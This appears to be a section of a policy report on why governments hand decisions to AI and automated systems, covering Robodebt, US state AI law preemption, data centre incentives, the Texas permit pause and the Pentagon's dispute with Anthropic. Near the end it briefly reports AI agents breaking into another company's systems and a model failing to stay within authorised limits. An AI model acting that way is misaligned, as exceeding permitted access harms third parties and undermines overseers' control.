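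The shortage of staff is enough to explain Estonia's automatic child benefits, which don't help deter an invasion. Estonia does take the threat from neighbouring Russia seriously, as its backup data centre in Luxembourg shows. It is also motivated by growth, and its e-Residency programme has attracted foreign entrepreneurs who run Estonian companies online and pay some of their taxes in Estonia.

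### The United Kingdom: old powers and new ambitions

British law has let computers make decisions on social security since 1998. The Department for Work and Pensions now also uses machine learning to pick out applications for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. Officials review these cases before refusing payment. An internal assessment in 2024 found that the model disproportionately selected some groups by age, disability and nationality. The department thought this acceptable because an official takes the final decision. That is a weak defence, since an innocent applicant can wait longer for money because the model picked out the application.

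Evidence on whether AI makes office work more productive is mixed. In a government trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, 20,000 officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product separately and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. People may overestimate the time they save, or use it for work that nobody measures.

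Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented his AI plan in January 2025 as a way to "win the global race", by which he meant an economic race. The plan covered data centres and AI companies as well as public services. When ministries explain individual tools, they cite fraud, paperwork and waiting times, as the housing ministry did with PlanAssist. The race seems to matter more in speeches about general AI policy than in decisions about particular tools.

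### Growth, efficiency and control

| Government | Competition for growth or rank | Efficiency | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | First in the world, attractive to investors | Lower costs, faster services | Small part of the stated case |
| China (courts) | Vague references to national strength | Fewer routine tasks for judges | Corruption, uniform sentences, political loyalty |
| Estonia | Foreign entrepreneurs | Small population | Small part of the stated case |
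| United Kingdom | "Global race" in national AI plans | Backlogs and paperwork | Benefit fraud |
| Pakistan (courts) | None given | Backlog, too few judges | None given |

Efficiency is the only reason listed in every row, and no row lists military rivalry. Governments have good reason to cite efficiency, because saving taxpayers' money sounds better than monitoring judges. But Pakistan's backlog and Estonia's small population are verifiable facts, and they would lead a government to automate even if it did not care what its neighbours were doing.

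Rivalry may still affect how armies delegate. Civil offices can delegate sooner because their mistakes usually do less harm. Abu Dhabi can cancel a licence renewal it made in error, but an army cannot undo an air strike. To isolate the effect of rivalry, one would have to compare tasks in which errors do similar harm, such as travel bookings in a defence ministry and in a health ministry. On present evidence, states readily delegate without an enemy when errors do little harm, so rivalry is most likely to make a difference when errors are serious.

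### Is a capable bureaucracy an advantage over rivals?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology, thinks civil administration is itself part of the competition between states. McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that writers on AI rivalry pay too much attention to chips, energy and talent. He says bureaucracies have allowed states to support bigger armies, populations and economies since the Qin dynasty. He adds that AI could let them make better decisions faster, and that defence will increasingly depend on this. Governments that modernise first can also export their systems and standards, as China has done with its smart-city technology and India with its digital identity and payment software.

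If McBride is right, rivalry could put pressure even on the planning offices that seemed exempt under the formal models. Besides loft conversions, these offices may approve power lines and data centres, and a country that takes years longer over thousands of these projects becomes weaker. Each decision has a tiny effect, but together they could weaken a country enough to make its government worry about its rivals.

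The UAE fits this argument best. Its leaders treat administration as a national asset and want other countries to copy their model. Estonia fits the part about influence, since Finland uses the data exchange system that Estonia developed. But Estonia's excellent administration has not made it a military power, and it relies on NATO for its defence. The United States is a harder case for McBride because, by his own account, it leads in AI but lacks a clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy. Either this will hurt it later, or chips and companies matter more than he thinks.

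He also gives no example of a government that automated an office because a rival had done so, although he calls the transformation "inevitable". His argument about exports gives a country a reason to sell software abroad, but not to let software make decisions at home. Faster decisions add to a state's capacity only if they are right.

### Automated decisions that governments withdrew

Australia's government expected a scheme known as Robodebt to save more than a billion Australian dollars. From 2016, software compared people's benefit payments with their annual income from tax records. It divided that income evenly over the year, even for people who had worked for only part of it. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software would treat their income as A$1,000 a fortnight all year and issue a demand for some of the benefits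 back. Officials had previously checked such cases with employers, but now recipients had to prove that the software was wrong. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and had to refund about A$750 million that it had collected.

| Case | What the software did | Time before it stopped | What helped to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment benefits | Accused claimants of fraud, often without human review | About two years | A lawsuit and press reports |
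| Australia, Robodebt | Calculated debts from average income | More than three years | A test case in court |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Scored applications for risk of error or fraud | About seven years | Journalists and members of parliament |
| England, school exams in 2020 | Changed the grades teachers had predicted | Four days | Protests by pupils and parents |

None of these governments was responding to a military rival. Three wanted to save money or catch fraud, and England had cancelled its exams because of the pandemic. Only the Dutch system used machine learning. The other governments let simple software make the decisions. Michigan reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that its system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

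The Dutch scandal lasted longest, although officials reviewed the applications that the model scored as risky. According to Amnesty International, they were not told why an application had scored high, and being a foreign national could raise the score. Officials also demanded full repayment from parents who had made small mistakes. People had set that policy, so switching off the model alone would not have fixed the problem.

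England reversed its decision quickly because hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Those predictions also gave the government an alternative it could use immediately. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately, and many assumed the mistake was their own. Some won their cases at a tribunal, but the Australian government did not appeal, which kept the question of legality out of the higher courts. It conceded in 2019, when a test case was about to produce a binding judgment.

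Elections and independent courts make such reversals easier, but authoritarian governments sometimes correct abuses too. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to demand their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials but did not let the customers challenge the system in court, and the health codes remained in use for months.

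Stopping these programmes embarrassed the governments and cost them money, but gave no rival an advantage. An army that withdrew a faulty targeting system during a war might give its enemy an advantage, and the people the system had wrongly selected could not appeal. Michigan made it harder to return to human decisions by cutting about a third of its unemployment agency's staff around the time it introduced its system. The UAE plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, but none of its published targets is about keeping enough people who can do the work without them.

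## How firms, regions and agencies act on the race at home

A government that fears a rival state can pass the pressure to hand decisions to AI on to companies, regions and officials who never deal with that rival. Companies feel this pressure through competition for customers. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims at half the usual cost and lowers its premiums, its competitors have to automate too or lose business. That would happen without any foreign rival, but the government can speed it up by subsidising compute or relaxing the rules on automated decisions.

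So far, few companies seem to have gained enough from AI to drive competitors out of the market. *The Big AI State*, Chen's policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, cites 2025 figures in which nearly eight in ten companies used generative AI and about as many saw no change in their profits. In August 2026, 37% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey reported some effect on operating profit.

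Regions compete for the money that data centres bring, and officials may have to show that they use AI. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum ties funding partly to the use of AI, and the UAE judges ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. People who object are told that the rival country will win. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

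### The race argument in Washington

In January 2025 President Trump replaced his predecessor's main order on AI with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". His administration then turned its attention to state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describe federal attempts to override such laws.

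| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws in court and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
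| July 2026 | A draft Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a draft |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models | A sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The December order describes the United States as being in a race with its adversaries, which American companies can win only if they are free of burdensome regulation. Senators had heard much the same argument before they voted 99 to 1, but some Republicans cared more about keeping state laws on matters such as children's safety online.

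Colorado is the most likely case of federal pressure making it easier to delegate decisions to AI systems. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and it would have made companies assess the risk of discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado might have weakened the act even if the federal government had never raised competition with China. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

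Companies also make arguments against state laws that don't involve competition with a rival country. CCIA estimates that overriding the laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on an assumption that AI would be adopted faster. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained that some states require age checks while restricting the personal data needed for them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

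The administration could do more without Congress on permits and subsidies. Chen describes three executive orders, on data centres, coal and nuclear power, that direct agencies to exempt more projects from environmental analysis, which gives residents fewer chances to object. The administration has also offered federal land to developers, as President Biden had begun to do, and bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry, including about 10% of the chip maker Intel.

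### Who gains from the race argument

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the race argument is one of the industry's most valuable assets because it brings companies government support and makes any demand for accountability look like a threat to the nation. According to the institute, people with industry interests used the argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. OpenAI has argued that national security requires a broader right to train models on copyrighted work.

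These cases show that companies use the argument, but not that it decided the outcomes. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone talked about an AI race with China. Chen also disputes the idea that companies simply want the government to leave them alone. In his view, the administration is using a great deal of state power to help them, and a later government could use the same power to help workers.

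The argument from rivalry with China can also hurt companies. Export controls closed much of the Chinese market to Nvidia, and AI Now reports that Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle were deeply unhappy about limits on chip sales abroad. The government would hardly have introduced these controls if rivalry were only an excuse for helping business, though it has since let some sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.

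Economic growth is another reason to support the industry, separate from competition with China. Chen cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology. The estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses. Still, any president would hesitate to slow an industry that accounts for so much growth.

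A different objection is that the United States and China are pursuing different goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. If that is its main goal, an American law that slowed work on superintelligence would not let China win.

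People who think the rivalry is real point out that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have named artificial general intelligence as a goal, and that China doesn't need superintelligence to gain power from AI in factories and weapons. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the danger seriously enough to recommend an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. This reply is convincing for advanced chips and military AI, but much weaker for a law on hiring software, which would do little to slow American weapons development or the training of the largest models.

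### How American states bid for data centres

American states compete for data centres much as countries do, and more than thirty of them exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Texas has offered qualifying projects a 20-year exemption since 2015, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). Without an exemption, the state's 6.25% tax would bring in $62.5 million on $1 billion of servers, and it would apply again every few years when owners replace them.

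These exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found that Texas had raised its cost estimate for 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion within two years. In Virginia, the legislature's audit commission put the cost at $928 million for fiscal year 2023. The commission has estimated that 90% of the subsidised investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption, but that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up.

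Much of that investment would presumably have gone to another American state, so the exemptions partly move data centres between states instead of adding to the national total. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state incentives costs the owner only about 3.4% of a site's value. If every state ended its exemption, most projects would probably still go ahead, but a state that acts alone risks losing them to a neighbour. American states competed in the same way for car factories long before AI, so this kind of competition can happen without a foreign rival.

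Local benefits are also hard to predict. Oracle representatives have said that the Stargate site in Abilene will create 1,000 long-term jobs and bring the city about $30 million a year even after a tax reduction, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Both job figures appear in Kern (2026), *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, which also reports that rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%.

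Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and rarely over what the computers are used for. In July, New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose restrictions or otherwise opposed development in 40 of them, Mesa reports. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*.

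### The Texas pause

Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called it the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was running for re-election as rural voters grew angrier, and he said the state should end the tax break.

On 3 August Abbott stopped grid approvals until regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects waiting for a connection. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reports that the queue held requests from more than 1,800 projects for 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the new requests were for data centres. Much of this demand was never real, since developers can request power at several sites and build at only one. The head of the state's utility commission had already said that many of the projects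 would not go ahead.

Abbott extended the pause on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The order had no fixed end date, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*. But nobody had changed the agency's automated filing system to follow the order, so it continued to approve some construction permits. Two advocacy groups discovered this in October. The agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper so that staff would review each case. Software can cause this problem whether or not it uses AI.

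Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after it. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. ERCOT had answers from 93% of the companies but did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The timing suggests that Abbott wanted the pause partly to win votes, although the large number of requests also gave him a good reason to check them.

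Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and new laws would generally not apply before September. Since winning, she has told CNN that she does not hate data centres, so the moratorium may be a way to bargain for better terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the military could do with Anthropic's models. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July the company won a contract worth up to $200 million. Two months later the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth's memorandum later extended to all contracts for AI services.

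Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful technology it has bought.

Shortly before the final break, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 4 March the Pentagon issued formal notices under two laws, and Anthropic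 challenged them in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law on supply chain risk in military systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin suspended the label in March and struck it down on 27 August | Two of three appeal judges upheld the label on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Claude's built-in restrictions could stop it from doing military work |

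The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish a critic, and that Anthropic had no secret access to models in national security systems. She also thought the Defense Production Act proposal was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since it treated Claude as essential. In Washington, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once.

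The remaining label covers work for the Pentagon, including by its contractors, but not work for the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

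The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagree about what Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

### What a company can achieve by refusing

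Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The ban on contractors did more damage, and Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions in lost business. A company that sold mainly to the military could hardly have refused.

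Despite the refusal, American forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed. The Pentagon could not replace the model quickly. In September officials were planning to move the last classified work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after Trump's order.

The other suppliers weakened Anthropic's position by agreeing to step in. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to cooperate. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If those limits are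 as strict as they sound, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to letting Anthropic enforce them. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could stop a use it considered forbidden.

The appeals court's ruling could matter more than the loss of one supplier, because any company that builds restrictions into a model now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat those restrictions as a security risk. Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, makes this argument in its petition, but the concern follows from a test that ignores the supplier's motives.

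### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

Some people who build AI reject the argument that America must go as fast as it can. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

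That choice fits an assurance game. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but if it slows down alone, its competitors may overtake it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Executives also have commercial reasons to favour a slower pace, which would save money and could make it harder for new competitors to catch up.

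Trump rejected the idea. Within days he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But on 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

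The accord could help if auditors find problems that a company would otherwise ignore, but its published terms set no limit on the speed of development and do not cover military use. Anthropic signed it four days after the court upheld the Pentagon's label, so the administration could evidently treat the company as both a partner in safety and a risk to national security.

### What opponents have slowed down

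The clearest delays have been in building data centres, but they have been small so far. The Texas permit freeze lasted eight weeks. In the Carnegie model, even a three-month delay costs the owner of a large site less than 2% of its value. Work could continue on sites that already had permits and power, and by September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene.

Future delays could be larger. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* quotes the investment manager Dan Ives, who expects that 10% of the data centres planned in the United States "will not happen now". Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think Hinojosa's victory will raise costs more than it reduces building in Texas. Both are early guesses that leave out projects that move to another state or abroad.

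In Washington, opponents have mostly blocked changes. The Senate's 2025 vote kept state AI laws in force, and the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 make a sweeping federal override of those laws less likely. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Politicians can evidently win elections while ignoring the race argument, at least on data centres.

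AI companies have slowed some of their own work, mainly because of accidents. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems, and paused more in September after a further incident. It also shelved the public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The company acted because its own systems could cause harm and embarrassment, though public criticism may have made it more careful.

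There is no good evidence that any of this has reduced the number of decisions the US government hands to AI. Fewer data centres would do that only if compute became too scarce or expensive for government work, and agencies would probably be among the last customers to lose access. Laws like Colorado's original act affect delegation more directly because they regulate the decision itself, but they have attracted far less public attention than noise and electricity bills.
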